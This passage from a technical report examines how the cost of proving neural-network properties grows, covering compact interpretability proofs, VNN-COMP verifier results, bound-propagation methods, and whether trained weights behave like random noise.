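The proof is short because of a symmetry. Changing x or y only changes which point plays which role. There is a unit for every pair of points, so the same 25 contributions appear in a different order and the totals stay the same. The right answer therefore leads by the same margin for all 14,400 inputs, so one run of the idealised network is enough to find it.

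The program then has to bound the difference between the idealised network's scores and the real ones. It counts each input as correct if its margin is larger than this bound.

Each score is a sum over 128 units. The program multiplies the lengths of the vectors involved instead of computing this sum for all 120 answers. This shortcut again ignores the signs, and for unrelated vectors with 128 coordinates it gives a result about 11 times too large. But the program uses it only at the last step, after computing the units' activations for each input.

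The work required by brute force grows with the cube of the number of rearrangements, while the work required by the proof grows with the square. With 120 rearrangements, brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and the proof took 0.75 seconds.

The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. The average guaranteed accuracy was 50.4%. Wu and colleagues found that 45 networks did not fit the explanation. The symmetry argument fails for these networks because in some the fixed direction varied from unit to unit, and in others some pairs of points had no unit. For the 55 networks that did fit, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

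There were similar failures on other tasks. The explanation did not fit 48% of the networks trained on rearrangements of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The researchers also tried to bound the networks' loss instead of their accuracy, but got no meaningful results.

### An explanation that passed weaker tests

Wu and colleagues also wrote a proof based on an earlier explanation of the same networks, that each unit responds almost identically to all the rearrangements in certain blocks. The explanation is true, but the proof guaranteed 0% for every network. The explanation doesn't specify how strongly a unit should respond to each block, so the program had to use the worst case. The idealised network still had a positive margin, but the bound on its difference from the real network was much larger.

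The earlier researchers had tested their explanation by altering parts of the network and checking how its performance changed. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that do addition with 53 numbers. No such blocks exist there because 53 is prime, yet the tests gave the same results, so passing them is only weak evidence for the explanation. Wu and colleagues don't treat a failed proof as strong evidence against an explanation either, because the bound they derived from it may be too pessimistic.

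### What limits these proofs?

Gross told Filan that essentially all of the work in these proofs goes into error terms. Showing that the idealised algorithm is right takes almost no computation. For addition, someone derives an identity once on paper, and for rearrangements, one run of a simplified network is enough. The rest of the work is comparing the idealised network with the real one, and Gross said the techniques for this carried over from the largest-of-four transformer to both later studies.

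The rearrangement networks show that these error terms need not ruin a proof. When the explanation fit, the proved accuracy was usually close to the true one. But that tightness depends on examining every input separately. Wu and colleagues also give a formula that bounds the difference using only the largest vectors in each matrix. It would reduce the growth in work by another factor of 120, but its bounds can only be looser.

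The 45 unexplained networks failed for a different reason, because the program had no correct idealised algorithm for them and so no useful margin to compare with the error. Better bounds on noise would not have helped, at least until someone worked out what those networks do.

### From toy networks to a small language model

Instead of working out an idealised algorithm for a language model by hand, Gross and others hoped to get one automatically from a crosscoder, which is a second network that learns a dictionary of features. It describes the activations in many layers of the language model at once with a single short list of active features and their strengths. A proof would use it as follows:

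1. Store a ready-made list of features for every input in a dataset.
2. Reconstruct the last layer's activations from the features and compute how well the model would perform if the reconstruction were perfect.
3. Bound the error in the first layer's reconstruction and follow it through the network. At each layer, the new bound is the old one times the most that the layer can enlarge a difference, plus any error the layer adds.

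Calculating the added error for every input would take as long as running the model on the whole dataset, so the proof has to treat features separately and bound how much they affect one another. Gross told Filan that if the proof treated each feature alone, all the other active features would count as errors that may be just as large. Checking pairs of features makes it possible to identify the strongest feature at each unit and count only the others as errors.

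The number of model runs then grows with the square of the number of features. A dictionary of 1,536 features would need about 2.4 million runs, which saves computation only if the dataset has more inputs than that. With a million features, it would need a trillion runs. Gross acknowledged that the method might save nothing over brute force.

In the same 2025 interview, he said the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous, guaranteeing nothing useful, unless there were nearly as many features as inputs. The error bound grows too quickly from layer to layer.

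*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, published in June 2026, confirmed this by testing the approach on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. It got useful bounds for single layers of non-linear units but could not get one for the whole model. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a unit.

The other 70% mattered to the model's performance. Keeping only the strongest feature at each unit in the middle layer left just 10% of the performance that the crosscoder had preserved. In the largest-of-four transformer, by contrast, deleting the leftover terms did no harm. The proof for this language model therefore fails at least partly because the explanation leaves out important interactions.

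The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on every contribution except the strongest. This raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 92% with about 25% more reconstruction error. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature preserved 63% of the performance instead of 10%. However, the reconstruction was worse in deeper layers. Even with all their features, the crosscoders preserved more than 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance but only 13% of the last layer's.

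The 2026 paper names only three earlier compact-proof studies: the one on the largest-of-four transformer and the two on addition and rearrangements. Gross was involved in those three and in the 2026 paper, so the evidence comes from a small group of researchers, and others might find better methods. He told Filan that he didn't expect compact proofs about language models as companies deploy them, beyond merging nearly identical inputs, unless developers retrain the models to make proofs easier.

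## How does verification cost grow with network size?

Every compact proof so far began with people working out how a particular network operates. General-purpose verifiers are programs that skip this step. They take a network and a precisely stated property, and search for either a proof of the property or an input that violates it. They have succeeded on a network with 138 million weights, mainly because the properties they check are much narrower than a claim about average accuracy.

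### One small region of inputs

The most commonly verified property is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input leave the network's answer unchanged. For example, if a network correctly labels a photograph as a cat, a verifier tries to prove that the label stays the same when each of the photograph's color values can change by up to a fixed amount. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 3,072 such values, each from 0 to 255. If each value can move up or down by one, the proof covers up to 3^3,072, or about 10^1,466, images, which is far too many to run through the network one by one. These images all look the same to a person, and they make up only about one in 10^5,900 of the possible images of that size. The proof does not apply to any other photograph.

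The small region helps because most units can't switch on or off within it. Suppose a unit's sum is 5 for the original photograph and no allowed change can move it by more than 1. The unit then stays on throughout the region and passes its sum along unchanged, so the verifier can multiply out the matrices on either side of it. Only the unstable units, whose sums can change sign within the region, prevent this. If the claim covered all inputs, nearly every unit would be unstable.

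### Interval bounds

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which works out the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, one layer at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer has two units:

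y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ − x₂

The second layer adds y₁ and y₂ to get 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval bound propagation computes that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, then adds the two intervals to get −4 to 4. This is twice as wide as the true range because y₁ and y₂ can't both be 2, since y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

The same thing happens if the units replace negative sums with zero. The output is then

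z = max(0, y₁) + max(0, y₂)

It really lies between 0 and 2, but the interval method gives 0 to 4.

In general, the width of each new interval is the sum of the old widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. Dropping the signs like this also raised the bound on the attention noise from 1.85 to 97. In the random matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the absolute values in a row add up to about 26. Each such layer would make the intervals about 26 times wider, even though a typical small change would stay about the same size.

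### Linear bounds

A family of methods called CROWN keeps track of where each value came from. It bounds every unit by linear formulas in the original inputs, so that y₁ + y₂ simplifies to 2x₁ and nothing is lost. Unstable units need an approximation, because max(0, y) is not a linear formula. If y lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

λy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ from 0 to 1. The upper limit is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so the line is y/2 + 1, and

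z ≤ (y₁/2 + 1) + (y₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This is better than 4 but still above the true maximum of 2. For the lower limit, a slope of 0 gives the exact answer of 0, while a slope of 1 gives −2. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to find good ones.

These bounds take more computation than intervals because the verifier must trace each unit's formula back through every earlier layer. For L layers of h units each, that is about L²h³/2 multiplications, compared with Lh² for running the network once. Doubling the width multiplies the work by eight and doubling the depth multiplies it by four, so the growth is steep but not exponential. By the same formula, bounding a plain network with 100 layers of 10,000 units (10 billion weights) would take about as much work as running it on half a million inputs. AI companies could easily afford that, but the bounds would probably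 be too loose to prove anything.

In practice, verification runs out of memory before it runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed linear bounds for a network whose single hidden layer had 262,144 units and over a billion weights. This took 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor (GPU), or 13.5 gigabytes on each of two when they split the matrices. They measured only memory use and did not test whether the bounds could prove anything useful.

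### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. Suppose we want to prove that z in the example never exceeds 2.5. The linear bound of 3 is not enough, so the verifier splits on the sign of y₁:

1. If y₁ is negative or zero, the first term vanishes and z is max(0, y₂), which is at most 2. This case is finished.
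2. If y₁ is positive, the first term is exactly y₁. The linear bound is now y₁ + y₂/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 when both inputs are 1. The verifier therefore splits this case on the sign of y₂.
3. If y₂ is negative or zero, z is y₁, which is at most 2.
4. If y₂ is positive, z is y₁ + y₂, or 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

Three final cases prove the property. With m unstable units there can be up to 2^m cases, and exponential growth like this is expected in the worst case because the problem is NP-complete. If a verifier had to try every combination, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more units in the same time. But the verifier stops splitting a case as soon as its bound is tight enough to prove the property there, so tighter bounds mean fewer cases. Modern verifiers also bound thousands of cases at once on a GPU.

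A verifier's running time exceeds the length of the proof it finds. Someone checking the proof computes one bound for each final case, whereas the verifier also spends time adjusting slopes and computing bounds that turn out to be too loose.

### Results from the verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams choose a machine with a single GPU.

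Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. However, almost a third of the questions concern tiny networks that classify sentences. Without those questions, it settled 91%.

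This table gives its results on eight of the 24 benchmarks (sets of related questions) in the main track. Some of the time limits are averages.

| Networks | Weights | Input values that can vary | Time limit | Proved | Counter-examples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
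| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic-sign networks with mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
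| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved every property of VGG-16, the largest network, but only 62% of those for transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. The choice of properties partly explains this. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, whereas the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude properties that simple linear bounds could prove.

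Verifiers can also prove claims about every possible input if the inputs have few dimensions. One benchmark has control networks with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights. Its properties must hold over the system's whole range of states, and three tools settled all 12 questions. Another benchmark encodes 3-SAT puzzles as networks, much like the construction behind the NP-completeness result. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, but the puzzles have at most 100 variables.

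Older results can make verification look harder than it is now. When researchers first tested the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, some questions took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within the limit of about two minutes each, often in a few seconds. Progress has continued on some larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 129 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions. A year later it settled 160, but its count on the vision transformers fell from 125 to 123.

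Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, settled 3,108 questions with similar methods and left most of the same benchmarks unfinished. Two researchers built it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. AI can evidently write a competitive verifier quickly, but this one did not overcome the limits of existing methods.

### How far to trust the answers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. In 2025, a tool called NNV reported proving 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 of the reported proofs were wrong. The errors may come from a faster method in NNV that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

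In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed the questions with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

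Like the compact proofs, many verifiers ignore rounding. General-purpose software verifiers can analyze the program as it runs, including rounding, but they can handle only much smaller networks. In tests reported in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), they solved fewer than 10% of the questions about whole networks and could handle networks of at most about 64 to 512 units.

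### Why some questions stay open

A verifier can fail because its bounds are too loose, because there are too many cases, or because the property is false and no one has found the counterexample. The competition provides some evidence about each.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits into cases. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. It proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved for a set of malware classifiers, but only 54 of the 139 for ACAS Xu. So one set of simple linear bounds for the whole region was probably not enough to prove most of the properties that α,β-CROWN proved. But the comparison exaggerates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and used simpler bounds.

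Few of the failures seem to occur because the property is false. The CIFAR-100 benchmark includes about 36 questions with known counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN found 33 counterexamples. So most of the 40 questions it left unsettled have no known counterexample, though some may have one that is hard to find.

Loose bounds and too many cases are harder to separate as causes of a timeout. A verifier splits a problem into cases only where its bound is too loose, so a search that runs out of time usually involves both. The competition reports don't count the cases each tool tried.

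### Wider and deeper networks

Comparing benchmarks can't isolate the effect of network size, because the tasks differ too. Ladner and colleagues report a comparison on a fixed task between standard and wider versions of networks whose designers had trained them to be easier to verify. α,β-CROWN tried to prove local robustness for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

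| Images and largest allowed change | Timed out: standard | Timed out: wide | Proved: standard | Proved: wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% | 27.8% | 28.4% |

In the first row, the wide network classifies more of the unaltered images correctly (85.4% against 83.5%), but the verifier proves robustness for fewer. This seems to be mainly because the verifier timed out on more images, not because the network is less robust. Subtracting the proved images and the timeouts from the correctly classified ones leaves about 11% for both networks, and these are the images with counterexamples. But the second row shows no such effect, and two widths per task are not enough to estimate a growth rate.

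The best controlled evidence on depth concerns the looseness of bounds, not running time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested networks that recognize handwritten digits, all with 256 units per layer. To save memory, they replaced some of the linear bounds on intermediate layers with interval bounds. This barely changed the final bounds with two layers, but moved them by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. The results fit the prediction that interval errors multiply from layer to layer, though again they cover only three sizes.

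Deep networks can be hard to verify even when they are narrow. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), verifying them becomes intractable at roughly the width at which they can first express complicated functions. This is a worst-case result, like NP-completeness, so it may not apply to trained networks.

Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in difficulty. Suppose a unit's sum y always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is always on. One can replace its output with

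2 + max(0, y − 2) − max(0, 2 − y)

which equals y but contains two unstable units. A program called Relusplitter makes networks harder to verify by turning stable units into unstable ones in this general way, without changing what the networks compute. In 2026 the two best tools still settled all 120 questions in the Relusplitter benchmark, but SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 true properties.

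None of these studies measures an exponential growth curve. 2^m is an upper limit on the number of cases, where m is the number of unstable units, not weights. The studies don't establish that doubling the number of units in a network squares the verification time, or that the success with VGG-16 carries over to larger regions of inputs, where many more units are unstable.

### Transformers and language models

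The competition's vision transformers are small by design, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and they use a simpler normalization step than usual. Verifiers have 100 seconds per image to check a property that allows each color value to move by one step out of 255. These networks are harder to bound than ones whose only non-linear step is replacing negative sums with zero, because they use softmax and multiply activations together.

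Some larger networks in the competition also contain transformer parts. In one benchmark, the networks generate road images and then estimate the distance to a car in them. These networks, some of which are vision transformers, have 500,000 to 68 million weights but only five inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 questions.

Language is also difficult to verify because a word can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be changed by 1/255. The sentence-classifier benchmark avoids this by using a language model to turn each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then proves that a small classifier gives the same answer for every point in a box around those lists. The proof covers the 4,000-weight classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers. The box may also leave out paraphrases that aren't in the benchmark.

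*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies formal bounds inside BERT-tiny, a two-layer language model. One property it considers is that an attention head gives the most attention to the same token throughout a region of inputs. The bounds for two different heads were the same when the region was a small ball around each input, but differed when the region was built from five paraphrases of a sentence. These guarantees cover one part of the model, not its final output. Extending the method to GPT-2, a larger language model, adds another error term because GPT-2 normalizes its activations before it computes attention.

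The compact-proof researchers likewise got useful bounds only for single layers of the story-writing model with 33 million weights. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Duong, Le and Nguyen on ZonoGPT, a method intended as a step toward verifying large GPT models.

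## Does training leave random-like noise in the weights?

Only experiments can show whether the small terms in a trained network behave as if they were unrelated. Gross and colleagues tested this on the leftover attention table of one transformer trained to find the largest of four numbers.

This table is the product of four matrices whose entries look close to normally distributed. To test whether the arrangement of the entries matters, the researchers shuffled them within each matrix, multiplied the matrices and recorded the largest difference between two entries in the same row. Over 100 trials, this difference was 1.31, plus or minus 0.13. Fresh draws from a normal distribution gave almost the same result. The trained table's value is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so the leftovers are not simply random numbers.

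Still, the independence assumption gives an estimate only about 30% too low, whereas the proof whose length grows only with the number of weights gives a bound 52 times too high. The estimate and the true value are both small compared with the step in attention from one token to the next, so the error would hardly change a prediction of what the network does. But the researchers report no such test for the other 150 networks. In the networks that add numbers on a circle, by contrast, the same assumption gave an estimate that was too high.

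Most of the excess seems to be in one part of the table. If the four matrices were unrelated, the Frobenius norm of their product would be about 1,932/32^1.5, or 10.7. The actual norm is about 12, so a typical entry is only about a tenth larger than it would be for unrelated matrices. The largest errors occur where both the last token and the token being scored are large numbers.

Gross and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data. When the largest of four random numbers is 60, the next largest is about 15 lower on average, but when it is 12, the gap is only about 3. Noise is therefore less likely to cause a mistake when the largest number is high, so training would do less to remove it. They did not test this. High maximums are also much more common, so a 60 with a 59 as the next largest turns up about 27 times as often as a 12 with an 11, which counts against this explanation.

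### Four meanings of "random"

When researchers say that part of a network looks like noise, they may mean any of four things:

- The entries look normally distributed. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) argument doesn't need this, because independent terms cancel whatever their distribution, as long as a few huge ones don't dominate. It is also weak evidence of randomness. Take the random matrix with 1,024 rows and columns and a spectral norm of about 2, and sort its entries into increasing order, row by row. The histogram stays the same, but the spectral norm rises to about 32. In any case, according to *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), weights in well-trained models typically follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails.
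- The singular values are spread out as they would be in a random matrix. This rules out strong patterns within a single matrix, which would upset an estimate based on independence.
- The small terms in one layer are unrelated to those in the next layer and to the activations they multiply. Cancellation across layers depends on this. If K were an exact copy of a random matrix Q, each would pass any test on its own, but the diagonal entries of QKᵀ would be about 1 instead of about 0.03.
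- Deleting the noise does not change the network's behavior. An interpretability researcher who leaves the noise out of an explanation relies on this. ARC's argument does not, since an estimate can include the noise's typical effect.

Researchers have examined the distributions and spectra of weights in large language models, and the effects of removing parts of the weights. The argument depends most on independence between layers, but few experiments test this directly, and the shuffling experiment covers only a tiny network.

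### Where relations between weights come from

Training starts from independent random numbers, so any relation between weights must come from the updates. In its basic form, an update to a weight matrix W is

change in W = −η × (δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + …)

Here aᵢ is the list of activations that enter the layer on example i, and η is the step size. The error signal δᵢ lists how fast the loss would rise with each of the layer's outputs. Each weight therefore changes by a sum of products, each of which is one activation times one entry of the error signal. If two activations always rise and fall together, the weights that multiply them receive the same updates throughout training. The updates therefore copy the structure of the data into the weights, including the small weights.

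The starting values are the main reason to expect independence. In directions that the data rarely use, the weights may stay close to where they began. But developers usually apply weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly less than 1 at each step. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) notes that GPT-3, Llama and Llama 2 all used a decay strength of 0.1. With an average step size of 0.0003, for instance, 100,000 steps would shrink the starting values to e^(−3), or about 5%, of their original size. Nearly everything left in the weights would then have come from updates.

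### A quantity that training conserves

For the query and key matrices, Q and K, one can work out a relation exactly. Attention scores depend on these matrices only through their product, M = QKᵀ. Let G be the matrix of slopes of the loss with respect to the entries of M. In gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps,

dQ/dt = −GK and dK/dt = −GᵀQ

Now compare QᵀQ with KᵀK. These are the tables of dot products between the columns of each matrix.

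1. QᵀQ changes at the rate −(KᵀGᵀQ + QᵀGK).
2. KᵀK changes at the rate −(QᵀGK + KᵀGᵀQ).
3. These rates are equal, so QᵀQ − KᵀK never changes, whatever the data or the loss.

If Q and K were single numbers q and k, training would keep q² − k² fixed. Suppose they start at 0.3 and 0.1, and training raises their product to 4. Then q ends at about 2.01 and k at about 1.99. They started out independent, with q three times as large as k, but after training they are nearly equal, so the size of one can be inferred from the size of the other.

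Weight decay of strength λ makes the difference QᵀQ − KᵀK shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt). Kobayashi and colleagues show that when this difference reaches zero, Q and K have the same singular values and the same right singular vectors, so the directions that Q stretches most are also the ones that K stretches most.

This makes the product larger than it would be if the factors were independent, but not by much. If Q and K have the singular values of a random square matrix, sharing all their directions makes the Frobenius norm of QKᵀ about 1.4 times as large. The signs of the individual terms can still be mixed, so most of the cancellation remains. Correcting for the effect also takes little computation, because multiplying the matching entries of QᵀQ and KᵀK and summing the results gives the exact sum of squares of the entries of QKᵀ. In the largest-of-four transformer, full sharing would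 by itself have raised the leftover table's norm from about 10.7 to 15. The actual norm of 12 suggests that the leftovers there share their directions only partly, if at all.

The relation is looser across non-linear layers. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) describes all the conserved quantities for several kinds of layer. For a single attention head, they all derive from QᵀQ − KᵀK and the matching difference for the two matrices that copy information. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a similar law links every pair of neighboring layers in a network without non-linear functions. A layer of units that replace negative sums with zero conserves only one number per unit, the sum of the unit's squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming ones. This relates the sizes of weights in neighboring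 layers but not their signs.

Real training takes finite steps, usually with an optimizer called Adam that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Marcotte and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent on small random batches roughly preserves the conserved quantities, with an error that grows with the square of the step size. For a simplified version of Adam, they found no conserved quantity except when each matrix is a single number. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measures the effect by training pairs of transformers that start out computing exactly the same function. They differ only by a rotation of the space between Q and K, which cancels in the product. The two stay alike under gradient descent, but Adam separates them at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differ by 56% in Frobenius norm.

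So the derivation doesn't carry over exactly to language models, but weight decay seems to have much the same effect there. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with Adam and weight decay on a memory task. The difference between the paired matrices shrank towards zero, and did so faster with stronger decay. They also examined the trained weights of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights. In the first attention head of each layer, the query weights and key weights that feed the same term of the attention score mostly matched in size. An estimate that treats the two matrices as unrelated in size would therefore be wrong for this model.

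### What the spectra of trained matrices look like

Researchers look for patterns in much larger networks by comparing the singular values of a trained matrix with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes matrices with independent entries. For the random matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, the law predicts values spread between 0 and 2, with almost none above 2. A trained matrix usually has a bulk of singular values that resembles this spread, plus some larger ones called outliers.

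In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argued that smaller and older networks have a clear boundary between bulk and outliers, while the best modern ones have a long tail that falls off gradually, like a power law. *Diffract* (2026) adopts this view and treats a heavier tail as a sign of stronger correlations and a better model. If the tail does fall off gradually, the boundary between pattern and noise in these networks is partly a matter of choice.

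Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, disagreed about the tails, which did not follow a power law in most of their networks. They also ran finer tests on image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG. One test compared the gaps between neighboring singular values with the distribution expected for a random matrix. It did not reject randomness in any of the 22 layers they list. Another test checked whether the coordinates of each singular value's direction looked like draws from a normal distribution, as they would in a random matrix. Most directions passed, and only those with the largest singular values clearly failed.

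They warn that a matrix can pass such tests and still contain something learned. Suppose one network has random weights and a second network of the same design learns to copy it perfectly. The copy's weights will look random too, although they contain everything it learned.

Weak patterns may also not show up in a spectrum. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a threshold below which a pattern produces no outlier. For a random matrix with singular values between 0 and 2, a rank-one pattern produces an outlier only if its strength exceeds 1. A pattern of strength 0.9 leaves the spectrum looking random, but an input aligned with it produces an output of about 0.9 in one particular direction, where independence would predict about 0.03. If ten layers each contained such a pattern, and each one's output direction matched the next one's input direction, the signal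 would still be about 0.35 after the last layer, ignoring the non-linear functions. No single layer's spectrum would show this, and an estimate that treated the layers as unrelated would miss it.

Language models have more visible structure than the image classifiers. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1. The query matrices departed most from the random prediction, while the matrices that write attention's output back to the rest of the network stayed closest to it. Directions whose singular values fell outside the random range tended to line up with the main directions in which the layer's input activations vary, while those inside the range mostly didn't. This is some evidence that the random-looking parts of these matrices are unrelated to the activations they multiply, though the test compares single directions and could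 miss a relation spread over many.

Weights in different layers are also clearly related. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, studied 11 transformers and found that some coordinates have unusually large weights in layer after layer. In Llama 2, coordinate 2,533 stands out in the query matrices of all 32 layers, and coordinate 1,512 in all 32 output matrices. A heuristic explanation can include these patterns because they have been identified, but they show that independence between layers can't be assumed without checking.

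### Deleting the part that looks random

If the random-looking part were irrelevant, a network should work as well without it. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) reports that setting the bulk singular values to zero did not reduce accuracy in earlier trained networks. Language models are different. Dewage and colleagues deleted randomly chosen singular values below their outlier threshold and tested the models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. Guessing gives 25% on both. The last row shows the results of deleting all the outliers instead.

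| Model and matrices | Share of singular values deleted | MMLU before and after | HellaSwag before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, all attention matrices | 27% | 35.2% → 29.2% | 76.1% → 75.4% |
| Llama 2, all attention matrices | 27% | 45.8% → 35.8% | 76.0% → 73.7% |
| Llama 2, all attention matrices | 36% | 45.8% → 32.9% | 76.0% → 71.0% |
| Llama 3, output matrices only | 36% | 66.0% → 60.6% | 82.1% → 78.9% |
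| Llama 3, value matrices only | 21% | 66.0% → 25.4% | 82.1% → 64.9% |
| Mistral, all outliers | 34% | 62.7% → 26.9% | 81.4% → 25.6% |

The value matrices contain the information that attention copies from one token to another. In Llama 3, deleting a fifth of their singular values, all from the part that looked random, reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU to chance.

The last row probably exaggerates how much the outliers matter. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise level from the median singular value. With the standard formula for the edge of the bulk, this method would label about 31% of the singular values of a random square matrix as outliers, and they report 34% to 37% for Llama 2. The low threshold doesn't weaken the other rows, because the values deleted there lie even further inside the range expected for a random matrix.

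Staats and colleagues found something similar when they deleted a tenth of Pythia's singular values at a time. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage, but in the layers of non-linear units, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle. In BERT, deleting the smallest tenth before further training on a question-answering task made no difference. Deleting it after that training sharply reduced accuracy, so small size is evidently a poor sign that a component is noise.

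Even random weights can matter. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier whose first two layers stayed frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for a fully trained network. They then deleted singular values making up 80% of the total in those two layers of both networks. The fully trained network kept 50% accuracy, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance, because its later layers had learned to use those particular random values. The frozen matrices would pass every test of randomness, but the later layers depend on them, so an estimate that assumed independence would probably predict chance accuracy for the intact network too.

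Deleting the small terms therefore shows whether they matter, whereas the shuffling test, which replaces them with random numbers of the same size, shows whether their arrangement matters. The language-model experiments in the table only deleted terms. Llama 3 might fail without its small value terms because their detailed arrangement contains learned information, which would be evidence against the independence assumption. Repeating the experiment with shuffled terms would help to settle this.

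### Interference between features

The overlaps between feature directions largely cancel if the directions are random. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to store more features than they had dimensions, and the directions the networks learned were often far from random. For example, the directions of five equally important features in two dimensions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

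In a pentagon, each direction has overlaps of 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81 with the other four. These add up to −1, whereas the overlaps of random directions would add up to zero on average. The large negative overlaps are mostly harmless, because the network replaces negative outputs with zero. Features that often occurred together also tended to get directions at right angles, where they don't interfere. Training therefore arranged the overlaps so that they did little damage on the training inputs. An estimate based on random directions would overestimate the interference on those inputs, and could underestimate it on inputs that combine features in unusual ways.

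Such measurements are harder to make in language models because nobody knows the true features. Researchers usually use the directions in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder instead, which works like a crosscoder but on a single layer. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* shows that the usual quality scores for these dictionaries are often about as good for a transformer with random weights as for a trained one. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the directions reflect anything the model has learned.

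Random directions are also a poor substitute for learned ones. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) made artificial activations by adding up about 100 of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. A test of autoencoder errors worked less well on these activations than on sums of directions an autoencoder had learned.

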